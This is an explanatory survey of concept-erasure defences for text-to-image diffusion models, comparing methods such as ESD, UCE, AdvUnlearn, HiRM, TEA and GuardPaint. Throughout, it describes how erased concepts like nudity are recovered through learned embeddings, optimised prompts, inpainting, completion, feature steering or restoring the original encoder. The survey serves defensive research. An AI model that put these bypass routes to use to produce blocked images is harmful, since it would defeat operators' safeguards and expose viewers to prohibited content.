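When a prompt asks for a garden covered in white flour and the model draws one, it has done what the prompt asked, just as it has when it draws a pizza for a prompt containing "pepperoni". The flour may look like snow, but it would in a photograph of a real garden too. The model would have failed if it had also drawn icicles and a snowman, because the prompt asked for neither.

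Attack success rates don't distinguish between these cases. The detectors in the AEGIS study examined only the pictures, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often the pictures showed what the prompts literally described. The nudity detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. These made up just over half of its 252 detections for synonyms in the unprotected version 1.4, so some of the 98 per cent may be unremarkable pictures of people. The study used only five harmless prompts resembling prohibited content for each concept. The steered model had a higher CLIP score on them than the unprotected one (35.32 against 33.12 for nudity), which is odd for a defence and may be due to chance.

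People could sort the cases by judging each picture twice, first without the prompt, for whether it breaks the rule, and then with the prompt, for whether it matches the description. A picture that breaks the rule and doesn't match the description is an error by the model. If the picture breaks the rule but matches the description, the encoder represented the words correctly and the denoiser drew them, but an operator may still reasonably want to block it. Rules against sexual or violent pictures are usually about what a viewer sees, and a viewer who comes across the picture online won't know that someone asked for flour.

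## Concept erasure: removal or avoidance

An operator could use concept erasure to stop the denoiser from drawing clocks, however users describe them. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the best-known methods in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* and wrote that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Within months, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, recovered erased concepts from models edited with this method and six others, without changing any weights. The edited models no longer responded properly to the concept's name, but they could still draw the concept.

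### Steering away from a name

The method, called ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), needs no pictures of the concept, only its name. It starts with two copies of the denoiser, one frozen and one in training. To erase clocks, the copy in training generates half-finished pictures for the prompt "clock". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in each picture twice, with the prompt and without it. From these two predictions, ESD computes what the edited copy should predict when it receives the concept's text embedding c:

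ε_θ(zₜ, t, c) ← ε₀(zₜ, t, ∅) − η · [ ε₀(zₜ, t, c) − ε₀(zₜ, t, ∅) ]

Here ε₀ is the frozen copy, ∅ is the empty prompt and η sets the strength, usually 1. This is the guidance formula with a minus sign. Take the earlier example, in which one number of the prediction was 0.20 without the text and 0.26 with it. The edited copy learns to predict 0.14 for the prompt. Guidance then amplifies the reversed difference when someone asks for a clock: 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.14 − 0.20) = −0.25, where the original model would have arrived at 0.65. (This assumes that training leaves the prediction without text at 0.20.)

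ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers of the U-Net, and ESD-u trains only the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for erasing an artist's style, because it mostly affects prompts that name the artist. They recommend ESD-u for content that should not appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. But when they erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles changed too.

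In both versions, though, the training target applies only to the text embedding of the chosen name. It doesn't specify what the model should predict for "a white dial with twelve numerals and two hands", so any effect on that prompt is a by-product.

Erasing one word can have only a small effect on related words. Fengpeng Li and colleagues used ESD to erase a single word for sexual content. The noise that the model predicted changed substantially for that word and its closest synonym, but much less for three related words. They also tested prompts that had all produced sexual content in the original model. After the edit, 20 per cent of the prompts still produced it, and this rose to 76 per cent when a search program altered the prompts.

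### Rewriting the keys and values

UCE (Unified Concept Editing), by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, skips the training. It changes the matrices W_K and W_V, which turn text vectors into the keys and values of the cross-attention layers. For each matrix, it finds the new version W that minimises

Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W′ cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W′ cⱼ‖²

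where W′ is the original matrix. The first sum runs over the concepts to erase. It makes the text vector cᵢ of each one produce the output that a substitute cᵢ* used to produce, so that "clock" might give the values of "wall". For an artist's name the substitute can be "art", and for unsafe content it is an empty prompt. The second sum runs over concepts to preserve and keeps their outputs as they were. Basu and colleagues used a similar least-squares calculation to edit the text encoder.

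The problem has an exact solution, which a computer finds in less than a minute, and one calculation can cover many concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists at once, the model's CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.32 to 30.08. When they erased 500, it fell to 21.06.

Because the matrices are linear, one can calculate how the edit affects every other text vector. If UCE erases only "clock", the output for any vector x changes by a fixed vector multiplied by one number. That number measures how much x overlaps with the vector for "clock", after allowing for the preserved concepts. If there is no overlap, the output does not change. The edit therefore acts on one direction in the space of text vectors, and a description of a clock that lies mostly outside that direction produces almost the same output as before.

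*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a later closed-form method designed to cover more wordings of a concept than edits tied to particular phrases. It bases its edit on what the cross-attention layers output during denoising, instead of on the text vectors that go into them.

### Tests that go beyond the prompt

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two possible results of erasure. In avoidance, the edit steers the model away from the concept when a prompt asks for it, but the model can still draw it. In removal, the concept becomes unlikely under any input. Testing with ordinary prompts can't show which has happened, because a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even for a string of random letters. If a model edited to erase clocks responds to "clock" with a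 coherent picture that has no clock in it, the model may be unable to draw clocks or may only have been steered away from them.

They therefore ran several tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They erased each concept separately with seven methods. Besides UCE and the two versions of ESD, these were:

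- RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit on text vectors that still bring the concept back.
- Task vectors, which train a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily and then move the original weights the opposite way.
- Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict noise *worse* on pictures of the concept.
- STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them.

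Two of the tests search for an input that makes the edited model produce the erased concept again. One, textual inversion, adds a made-up word to the prompt and, with the model frozen, adjusts the word's vector until the model predicts the noise in 100 example pictures as well as possible. The other uses a search program to optimise the prompt against the edited model.

Two more tests give the edited model part of a picture. For inpainting, Lu and colleagues covered the middle of a picture of the concept with a white square and had the edited model fill it in. For completion, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. In a final test, they added extra noise after every step, which lets the process deviate further from its usual path.

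The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The bottom row gives the percentage for other concepts, so higher is better there.

| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vectors | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Learned word | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
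| Optimised prompt | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Inpainting | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Added noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

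With ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful. However, a learned word raises recognition for UCE from 4.4 to 71.2 per cent, not far below the original model's 78 per cent, which shows that UCE avoids the concept rather than removing it. This agrees with Pham and colleagues, who had recovered ten erased objects in the same way. In their tests, recognition rose from 2.9 to 59.4 per cent for UCE and from 0.2 to 60.1 per cent for ESD. They suggested that such methods in effect filter the input.

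Gradient ascent comes closest to removal. Recognition of the erased concept was 0.6 per cent with a learned word and only 3.2 per cent even with completion after 10 steps. But recognition of unrelated concepts was 52.2 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for UCE, so few people would want to use the model. General damage can't fully explain the method's resistance to recovery, because the model lost roughly a third of its ability on unrelated concepts but nearly all of it on the erased one.

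STEREO resisted text attacks well, with recognition of the erased concept at 6.3 per cent for learned words and 3.7 per cent for optimised prompts. When it completed a picture that the original model had begun, recognition rose to 21.2 per cent after 10 steps. Training against adversarial text had evidently not made the concept unlikely under every input. Lu and colleagues accept that such methods fit neither category neatly, so avoidance and removal are better seen as two ends of a scale.

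Much of the apparent effect of the added noise comes from making many attempts at each prompt, although a user could do the same. For every prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures with different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP scored as most similar to the concept. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on other erased models. The average success rate was 39 per cent with the best of 24 pictures and 4 per cent with a single picture.

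### Putting a cat back

In their main experiment, published in November 2026, Shi and colleagues intervened inside the denoiser. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and recorded the output of selected parts of the U-Net in the original and the edited model.

To compare the two models, they used a sparse autoencoder trained only on the original model. This is a network that rewrites such an output as a combination of a few features (here at most 32) from a large learned set. At each of three places in the U-Net, they chose ten features that had responded strongly and consistently to "cat" in the original model but responded less after erasure. They then combined the ten features at each place, at the strengths they had in the original model, into a fixed direction.

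During generation, Shi and colleagues added these directions to the edited model's internal values at every step and every image position. They did not change the prompt or the weights. As a control, they added randomly chosen features at the same strengths.

They tried six erasure methods on 13 concepts. In 67 of the 78 combinations, erasure suppressed the concept well enough for a meaningful test of recovery. They counted a concept as recovered if the directions beat the random control by at least 20 percentage points in new scenes and passed a statistical test. The directions recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 combinations. Recovery was more common for objects and nudity (26 of 28) than for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos (14 of 39).

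The timing fits the results of other experiments on the denoiser. In a slightly larger set of runs, adding the directions at every step gave an average success rate of 24 per cent, compared with 19 per cent when adding them only in the first half of the process and 9 per cent only in the second half.

The count of 40 is generous because it includes any combination that recovered under either of the two rules Shi and colleagues used to choose where to intervene. One rule alone gave 22, and the other gave 37. Shi and colleagues reused test scenes while developing the method, and they describe these results as exploratory. A detector may also count fragments of an object, such as a patch of cat fur with no cat.

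They therefore ran a new test on a model from which UCE had erased cats, with everything fixed in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures made with the chosen directions, in none made with random ones, and in only 21 made by the original model. In a separate sample, people recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures, against 2 of 20 for the control. When the rest of the scene also had to match the prompt, the counts fell to 10 and 1. The effect is real but weaker than in the exploratory results.

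Like Lu and colleagues, the audit found that concepts suppressed by erasure can return, and that ESD-u resists this better than UCE. In the audit, 9 of the 13 concepts returned after UCE and 5 after ESD-u. The audit didn't include gradient ascent, task vectors or STEREO, so it can't confirm that any method comes close to removal.

Failing to recover a concept is also weak evidence that it was removed. Shi and colleagues warn that a negative result is "never a certificate that the concept is gone". The audit did not bring back Van Gogh's style after any of the three edits it was tested on, but a learned word restored the style in every test picture from the ESD-x model. Learned words recovered the concept in 56 of the 67 combinations.

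A positive result is harder to interpret because the directions come from the original model. In an early version of the experiment, Shi and colleagues added the cat directions to an ESD-x model while it was generating pictures of dogs. A cat appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 with random directions. The directions themselves contain information about cats. The edited model can still turn that information into a picture, but the experiment doesn't show how much the model had retained about cats by itself.

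### How much comes from outside

This objection applies to most tests that bypass the prompt. If a test supplies part of the concept, success may show only that the model can use that part.

Inpainting is the clearest case. The white square measured 225 × 225 pixels in a 512 × 512 picture, about 19 per cent of the area. The classifier judged the whole picture, including the 81 per cent that still came from a picture of the concept, so it isn't surprising that recognition stayed between 62 and 69 per cent for every method. The CLIP score inside the square is more informative. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. Even there, a model could continue the edges of a church from the surrounding picture without having learned anything about churches.

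Completion gives the erased model less information about the concept, but still a lot. The prompt has most of its effect in the early steps, so a latent that the original model has denoised for 10 steps may already contain the outline of a church.

However, all seven edited models started from the same kind of half-finished latent, and recognition after 10 steps ranged from 3.2 to 62.1 per cent. The latent can't explain that difference, so the test does measure something about the models, though not necessarily stored knowledge. Gradient ascent trains a model to make bad predictions for the concept, which could spoil a half-finished church that a model with no knowledge of churches would have completed. The fairest comparison would be a model trained from the start on images without churches.

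Pham and colleagues ran a small version of that comparison for learned words. They trained two models on pictures of handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's training data. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit, and in Stable Diffusion it worked worse for concepts that were probably absent from the training data. This is good evidence that a learned word mostly draws on what the model already contains. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the word is a single vector of 768 numbers that has to work from any random starting noise, so it can hardly store a finished picture.

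An embedding learned by textual inversion may still act as a description of the erased concept. Textual inversion was designed to capture new things from example pictures, so a model that has lost golf balls might assemble one from white spheres and dimpled surfaces. An operator who wants to prevent images of golf balls will not much care whether the model kept the concept or assembled it from other features.

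The objection is strongest against the experiments of Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. They ran the denoising process backwards on pictures of erased concepts to find a starting latent for each picture. Models edited with nine different methods closely reproduced the pictures from these latents. The latents were also not wildly improbable. On a scale where 1 means that the latents fit the expected random noise as well as latents from ordinary photographs do, the worst value was 2.49.

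Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the models still retain the concepts. But the method tailors the 16,384 numbers in a starting latent to one particular picture, so the latent could contain much of the information about the church. Running the same procedure on a model that had never been trained on churches would show how much.

Another approach is to measure *how much* help a model needs. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, adds a small push u to the predicted noise at each step and searches for the cheapest set of pushes that makes the concept appear. The cost is

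½ Σₜ ‖uₜ‖² Δt

where Δt is the length of a step. Two image classifiers have to agree that the concept is there. In the idealised theory, the lowest possible cost equals −log P, where P is the probability that the model draws the concept unaided. A concept that turns up in one picture in 1,000 would cost about 6.9, and a rarer one would cost more.

The measured costs averaged 258 for ESD, 146 for UCE and 4 for Safe Latent Diffusion, which leaves the weights unchanged. These figures often fell by 40 per cent or more when the search ran longer, so they can't be converted into probabilities, but their order is more reliable. Zhu also generated 1,500 pictures from each edited model with ordinary prompts and counted how often the concept appeared. In all 18 comparisons between two methods that had erased the same concept, the method with the higher cost produced the concept less often. Eleven of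 those comparisons were easy because they involved Safe Latent Diffusion, but the result also held in the other seven.

The pushes also bring in outside information, because the search relies on CLIP to recognise the concept. But this test reports the amount of interference as its result, while in the other tests the interference is a hidden advantage. By this measure, erasure makes the concept itself harder to reach, beyond blocking its name, and how much harder depends on the method.

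### The routes that stay open

Whether the knowledge was stored or supplied, a safeguard depends on who can provide the missing input. Completion with the original model is useful for diagnosis but pointless as an attack, since anyone who has that model can ask it for a clock. Inpainting matters more where a service runs an edited model and lets customers upload pictures for editing. Learning a new word requires access to the weights. A customer who can only type is limited to combinations of existing tokens. For UCE, such combinations succeeded in 26.8 per cent of Lu and colleagues' tests, although the search that found them also needed the weights.

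An edit can close one of these routes and leave the others open. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, point out that the key and value matrices of cross-attention make up only 2.23 per cent of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Editing them cuts the connection between a text and a concept but doesn't change the layers that assemble the picture, and knowledge of the concept is spread over many of those layers. When Deng and colleagues gave models with an erased concept a half-finished latent, the concept came back, even with erasure methods designed to withstand adversarial prompts. The problem grew as they erased more concepts from the same model.

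Editing the other layers, as ESD-u does, makes the concept harder to recover by either route but doesn't prevent it. Recognition with a learned word was 31.8 per cent, compared with 65.9 for ESD-x, and recognition after a 10-step completion was 36.9 per cent, compared with 54.8. Zhu likewise found models that needed a large push to draw the concept but still drew it under a text attack.

A prompt that doesn't name an erased concept can still make an edited model draw it, even when the text encoder works properly and the edit's arithmetic is correct. Suppose UCE has given "clock" the keys and values of "wall". A prompt describing a white dial, numerals and hands produces different text vectors. If these overlap little with the vector for "clock", the edit barely changes their keys and values. The rest of the denoiser is also unchanged, so it still draws the clock.

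## Which stage to repair

An operator who wants to stop a model from generating clocks can edit the denoiser, as ESD and UCE do, or edit the text encoder so that the denoiser no longer receives a usable description of a clock. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared the two options by applying the same kinds of training to each component. Their method, AdvUnlearn, worked much better on the encoder. In at least one later experiment, however, editing the denoiser worked better, and the encoder's advantage disappears once users can swap parts of the model.

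### Training against the inputs that still work

Plain erasure trains a model only on the concept's name, so other wordings may still produce the concept. AdvUnlearn alternates between two levels of optimisation. The inner level searches for an input that still makes the edited model draw the concept. The outer level trains the model so that this input stops working, while preserving its output for ordinary prompts. The search is repeated because an input that defeats one version of the model may not work against the next.

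In each of 1,000 rounds, the inner search takes 30 steps to adjust a vector in front of the concept's name. It tries to make the edited model predict the same noise as the original model does for the name. If c* is the input it finds, the outer level then reduces

L = L_ESD(c*) + γ · E ‖ε_θ(zₜ, t, c̃) − ε₀(zₜ, t, c̃)‖²

The first term applies ESD's target, which steers the prediction away from the concept, to c* instead of the plain name. The second term, weighted by γ, penalises the edited model for departing from the original model's prediction ε₀ on a retained prompt c̃, such as "a photo of a bench".

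A language model first filtered the 243 retained prompts to remove any that might lead to pictures of the unwanted concept. Without this filter, the final attack success rate was 38.03 per cent instead of 21.13, presumably because the second term then protected part of what the first was meant to remove.

### The same erasure in two places

The main test concerned nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A different search program from the one used in training altered prompts to try to bring the nudity back. The FID compares images generated from 10,000 ordinary captions with real photographs.

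| Training | Part changed | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| Plain ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| Plain ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Adversarial, without retained prompts | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Plain ESD in the text encoder has the lowest attack success rate, but it also badly damaged ordinary pictures, with an FID of 59.10. Every prompt passes through the encoder, and plain ESD has no term to keep the vectors of other prompts from changing. Two denoiser edits in the same study, EraseDiff and ScissorHands, did even more damage. They let only 2.11 and 7.04 per cent of attacks succeed, but their FIDs were 233.31 and 128.53, and they produced much the same picture whatever the prompt.

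In the U-Net, adversarial training alone reduced attack success to 43.48 per cent but lowered quality somewhat. Adding the retained prompts restored most of the quality but raised attack success to 64.79 per cent. The trade-off was better in the text encoder, where AdvUnlearn had almost the same FID as in the U-Net but about a third of the attack success.

FID takes no account of the prompts, so it misses any loss in how well the images match them. AdvUnlearn in the encoder lowered the CLIP score from 0.311 to 0.290, while plain ESD in the U-Net lowered it only to 0.302. But when Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.7 instead, the encoder version had a CLIP score of 0.300, close to plain ESD's, and an attack success rate of 36.63 per cent, half of plain ESD's. The encoder's advantage therefore doesn't come only from a larger drop in CLIP score.

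How much of it comes from adversarial training is unclear, because the study did not include an encoder trained with plain ESD and the retained prompts but without the search for c*.

### Changing the encoder with less training

AdvUnlearn needs an estimated 15 hours of training, according to a later paper. Two methods from 2026 also edit only the text encoder but are much faster. They differ in which layers they change and what they train those layers to do.

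Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, change only the first of the 12 blocks in CLIP's encoder. They chose it because Basu and colleagues had traced visual content to its self-attention layer. But their method, HiRM, takes its training signal from the last block:

L = (1/T) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − k·rᵢ‖²

Here hᵢ is the last block's output at position i for a prompt that names the concept, T is the number of positions and k sets the strength. The target rᵢ is a random direction in one version, HiRM-R, and comes from a suitable substitute in the other, HiRM-S, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Training adjusts the first block until the later, unchanged blocks produce an output close to the target when given the concept's name.

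Lee and colleagues tested the choice of training signal on a set of users' prompts for which the original model drew nudity 24.81 per cent of the time. A signal from the first block reduced this to 0.75 per cent, but the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from about 31 to 18.7, roughly the score of an unrelated picture. With a signal from the last block, nudity fell to 2.47 per cent and the CLIP score was still 30.1. They suggest that vectors in the first block contain basic features that many concepts share, so forcing them towards a random target damages everything built from them.

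The attack used to test AdvUnlearn succeeded 19.01 per cent of the time against HiRM-S and 22.54 per cent against HiRM-R, compared with 78.17 per cent against the original model. Against the quick edit to the first layer by Basu and colleagues, it succeeded 53.52 per cent of the time. HiRM-S also lowered the CLIP score only slightly, from 0.315 to 0.306, although it used no retained prompts.

*TEA* (Text Encoder Alignment; Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the whole encoder except the tokens' starting vectors. It uses pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, such as "a clock on a kitchen wall" and "a plate on a kitchen wall". A small network, the discriminator, predicts which kind of prompt a vector at one position came from. Training changes the encoder to make the discriminator predict incorrectly, while a second term keeps the vectors of the harmless prompts close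 to their original values. With 250 pairs, training takes about five seconds.

A mathematical bound motivates the method:

R(concept prompts) ≤ R(harmless prompts) + d/2

R is the probability that the model draws the concept. The distance d measures how well the best available classifier can tell apart the embeddings of the two kinds of prompt, and is zero if no classifier can. A denoiser that receives indistinguishable embeddings can't draw clocks for one kind of prompt and plates for the other.

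However, the bound concerns averages over the two kinds of prompt, and attackers look for exceptions. The bound also requires the best available classifier to be able to separate embeddings by how likely the denoiser is to draw the concept from them. TEA's discriminator is much weaker than such a classifier because it processes one position at a time, so fooling it does not guarantee a small d.

Even so, TEA cut the average success rate of three collections of adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.58 to 1.14 per cent. The rate was 32.62 per cent with plain ESD and 1.38 per cent with AdvUnlearn, but AdvUnlearn had a lower CLIP score, at 29.17, compared with 30.72 for TEA and 31.45 for the original model.

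GLoCE, a denoiser edit in the same comparison, also did well. It adds small modules to the denoiser that switch on when they detect the concept. Only 3.10 per cent of attacks succeeded against it, and its CLIP score was 30.16. So resisting ready-made adversarial prompts does not require editing the encoder. GLoCE was weaker against prompts optimised against the edited model. After each method had erased ten celebrities, such an attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time against GLoCE and 4 per cent against TEA, though the test used only 50 pictures.

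One experiment with TEA also tests how concepts spread through the text embedding. Farashah and colleagues repeated the training but applied the discriminator only at the positions of the words that named the concept. On one collection, attack success rose from 1.20 to 28.30 per cent. The concept evidently reached the denoiser through other positions, as it did when Stable Diffusion drew glasses without the vector for "glasses".

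Preserving related concepts is harder. When TEA erased ten celebrities, a face recogniser identified 82.6 per cent of the pictures of 100 other celebrities, down from 89.8 per cent before the edit. AdvUnlearn preserved fewer of the other celebrities, and some of its apparent success at erasure came from pictures with no face.

### Acting while the picture forms

A safeguard can also act during generation and leave the weights alone. Tan, Wang and Wang (2026), in *DTVI*, do this at two stages. DTVI (Dual-Stage Textual and Visual Intervention) first moves the text embedding away from directions associated with unsafe prompts, changing it by at most a tenth of its size. Then, at every denoising step, it corrects the outputs of the cross-attention layers. For one category of unsafe content, the correction is

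h̃ = h − max(0, β⟨h, v⟩) · v

where h is a layer's output and v is a vector of length 1 pointing from the typical output for safe prompts to that for unsafe ones. The setting β = 2 reverses the unsafe component instead of just removing it, so a component of 0.3 becomes −0.3. Outputs that point away from v stay as they are.

Tan and colleagues tested each step on its own in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using three collections of sexual prompts. The defence success rate is the percentage reduction in the number of unsafe pictures. Their FID measures how far pictures for harmless captions differ from those of the unprotected model, so it is not comparable with the FIDs for AdvUnlearn.

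| Where DTVI acts | Defence success | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 31.32 | – |
| Text embedding only | 54.19% | 30.86 | 19.30 |
| Denoiser only | 77.57% | 31.03 | 12.66 |
| Both | 92.99% | 30.66 | 20.54 |

This time repairing the denoiser worked better on all three measures, the opposite of the result for AdvUnlearn. But the table compares only two methods at particular strengths. When Tan and colleagues raised the limit on changes to the embedding, the full method's defence success on one collection rose from 68.42 to 92.92 per cent, while the FID worsened from 15.37 to 27.68. A stronger text step might be safer than the denoiser step, though its picture quality would probably still be worse.

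The two steps complement each other. If they failed independently, using both would prevent about 90 per cent of the unsafe pictures, and the measured figure is slightly higher. However, DTVI alters the generation of every picture, including harmless ones, and makes it slower.

Comparing the stages across papers is much less reliable than comparing them within one paper. Three of these studies tested ESD on prompts from the MMA-Diffusion attack, and the method looked anywhere from fairly effective to almost useless, depending on the set-up. Farashah and colleagues found that ESD cut the attack's success rate from 93.2 to 45.6 per cent, while Lee and colleagues found that it cut the rate from 67.9 to 57.4 per cent. Tan and colleagues, who erased seven concepts at once and used a different judge, found only 5.62 per cent fewer unsafe pictures.

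*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) repairs the picture itself, late in denoising. At the last two steps, it decodes the unfinished latent and passes the result to an image classifier. If the classifier finds nudity or violence, it marks the region, and a separate inpainting model proposes five replacements. The classifier then scores them for safety, fit to the prompt and visual quality. GuardPaint blends the best one into the latent only if it is safer than the original and good enough in the other two respects.

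This approach does not depend on the wording, so it could in principle catch visual synonyms that get past an edited encoder. Its measured benefits vary widely:

| Model | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| SD 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1 | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1 | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |

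On SDXL, three quarters of the attacks that had worked before still worked, although Dhoot and colleagues describe the result as "near zero". The attacks were already rather weak, so we can learn little from these numbers about how GuardPaint would handle prompts that nearly always succeed.

GuardPaint repairs only pictures that its classifier flags as unsafe, and the classifier missed 22 per cent of the nude pictures in its own test set. An attacker who knew the classifier could aim for pictures that it misses. A repair also takes seven to eight seconds per checked step in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and about 20 seconds per checked step in FLUX.1.

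### Typing prompts or holding the model

If users can only type prompts, there is a good case for editing the text encoder. It is smaller than the U-Net, so it can be quick to train. Every prompt passes through it, so one edit affects what all the cross-attention layers receive at every step. In causal tracing, only one layer of the text encoder was decisive, whereas many were in the U-Net.

An edited encoder can also protect models other than the one it was trained with. Zhang and colleagues trained one with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then installed it in two other models. Attack success fell from 95.74 to 16.20 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.14 to 61.27 per cent in DreamShaper, a customised model.

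A company that keeps its weights private can put a filter such as SafeGuider before the denoiser, use DTVI or the steering method from the AEGIS study during denoising, and check the finished image. Customers may still use a similar public model to find adversarial prompts and then type them into the service, so tests in which the attacker knows the model remain relevant.

Anyone who holds the weights can remove a safeguard in the text encoder as easily as install it. AdvUnlearn, HiRM and TEA all leave the denoiser unchanged, so putting the original encoder back restores the original model exactly, without an adversarial prompt. A user with the weights can also run the model without DTVI or GuardPaint.

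Even with the edited encoder in place, someone who can insert a learned word is more likely to recover erased content than someone who can only type a prompt. Learned words brought back nudity in 39.44 per cent of attempts against AdvUnlearn. They raised the success rate from 6 to 36 per cent for churches and from 14 to 48 per cent for parachutes.

The later papers on encoder methods acknowledge this limit. Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for "provider- or platform-controlled deployments". Farashah and colleagues assume that an attacker can inspect the weights when searching for prompts but cannot change the weights.

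Anyone who publishes weights therefore has to edit the denoiser as well, even though typed attacks often get past such edits. In an experiment with FLUX.1 by Lee and colleagues, 88.42 per cent of the prompts in one collection succeeded against the unprotected model. Applying ESD to the denoiser alone reduced this to 41.05 per cent, and adding the HiRM encoder reduced it to 12.63 per cent. A user who put the original encoder back would only raise the rate to 41.05 per cent, because the denoiser would still be edited.

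Two edits can also do more damage than one. Lee and colleagues took a denoiser from which another method, SPEED, had erased 50 celebrities, and paired it with a HiRM encoder trained against nudity. The 50 celebrities stayed erased, but recognition of other celebrities fell from 88.48 to 79.30 per cent, although the HiRM edit did not target celebrities.

### Why the best repair may be elsewhere

A text encoder is working correctly if it turns "clock" into vectors from which the denoiser can draw a clock. The denoiser learned what clocks look like from its training pictures. Erasing clocks in the encoder stops the pictures by making the encoder represent clocks wrongly. This can be a sensible way to block them, but the results for AdvUnlearn are not evidence that the encoder was faulty. The typo training in LEAF is different because it makes the encoder represent misspelt prompts more accurately.

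A failed repair also doesn't reliably show where a problem starts. Zhang and colleagues found that training only the text encoder's first layers gave too little protection against nudity, although training the first layer was enough for objects and styles. They contrasted this with the causal tracing results. But HiRM changed only the first block and had about the same attack success rate for nudity as AdvUnlearn, which changed more layers. Changing the first block could therefore work for nudity with a different training signal.

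A low score on the completion test by Lu and colleagues can come from a change in the text encoding the denoiser receives, as well as from a loss of stored knowledge. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on HiRM, with the edited model taking over after 5 steps. A classifier recognised the erased object or style in 9.4 per cent of the pictures, compared with 42.7 per cent for UCE and 32.5 per cent for ESD-u. HiRM looks closer to removal than either method by this measure, but it leaves the denoiser unchanged and able to draw everything it could before. The altered text encoding must have steered the denoiser away from the erased object or style in the half-finished pictures.

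To find out where an ability came from, researchers have to vary how the model acquires it, as Pham and colleagues did on a small scale with handwritten digits. A similar test for Stable Diffusion would keep the CLIP encoder fixed and train two denoisers, one with pictures of clocks and one without. If only the denoiser trained with clocks could draw one from the same text embedding, the ability would have come from the denoiser's training, no matter how well an edit to the encoder suppressed it.

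## Whether the findings hold for newer models

Newer open models use several text encoders together or a language model instead of a single CLIP encoder, and most use a transformer instead of a U-Net as the denoiser. Some findings from Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x still hold in these models, while others depended on CLIP or on cross-attention.

### The encoders that replaced CLIP

SDXL still uses CLIP, but with two encoders instead of one. DeepFloyd uses T5, and Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5. In FLUX.1, T5 provides the vectors for individual tokens, and CLIP provides only a summary of the prompt.

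Many of the latest image generators use language models that can also process pictures. Black Forest Labs (2025) chose a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model for FLUX.2. Qwen-Image and Krea 2 use models from Alibaba's Qwen family, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. *SeFi-Image* (2026) also uses a Qwen model and joins the outputs of several of its layers. *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter language model.

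| Model | Text encoder | Denoiser | How text reaches the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x | One CLIP encoder | U-Net | Cross-attention |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | U-Net | Cross-attention |
| PixArt-Alpha | T5 | Transformer | Cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Transformer | Joint attention |
| FLUX.1 | T5, plus CLIP's summary vector | Transformer | Joint attention |
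| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | Transformer | Joint attention |
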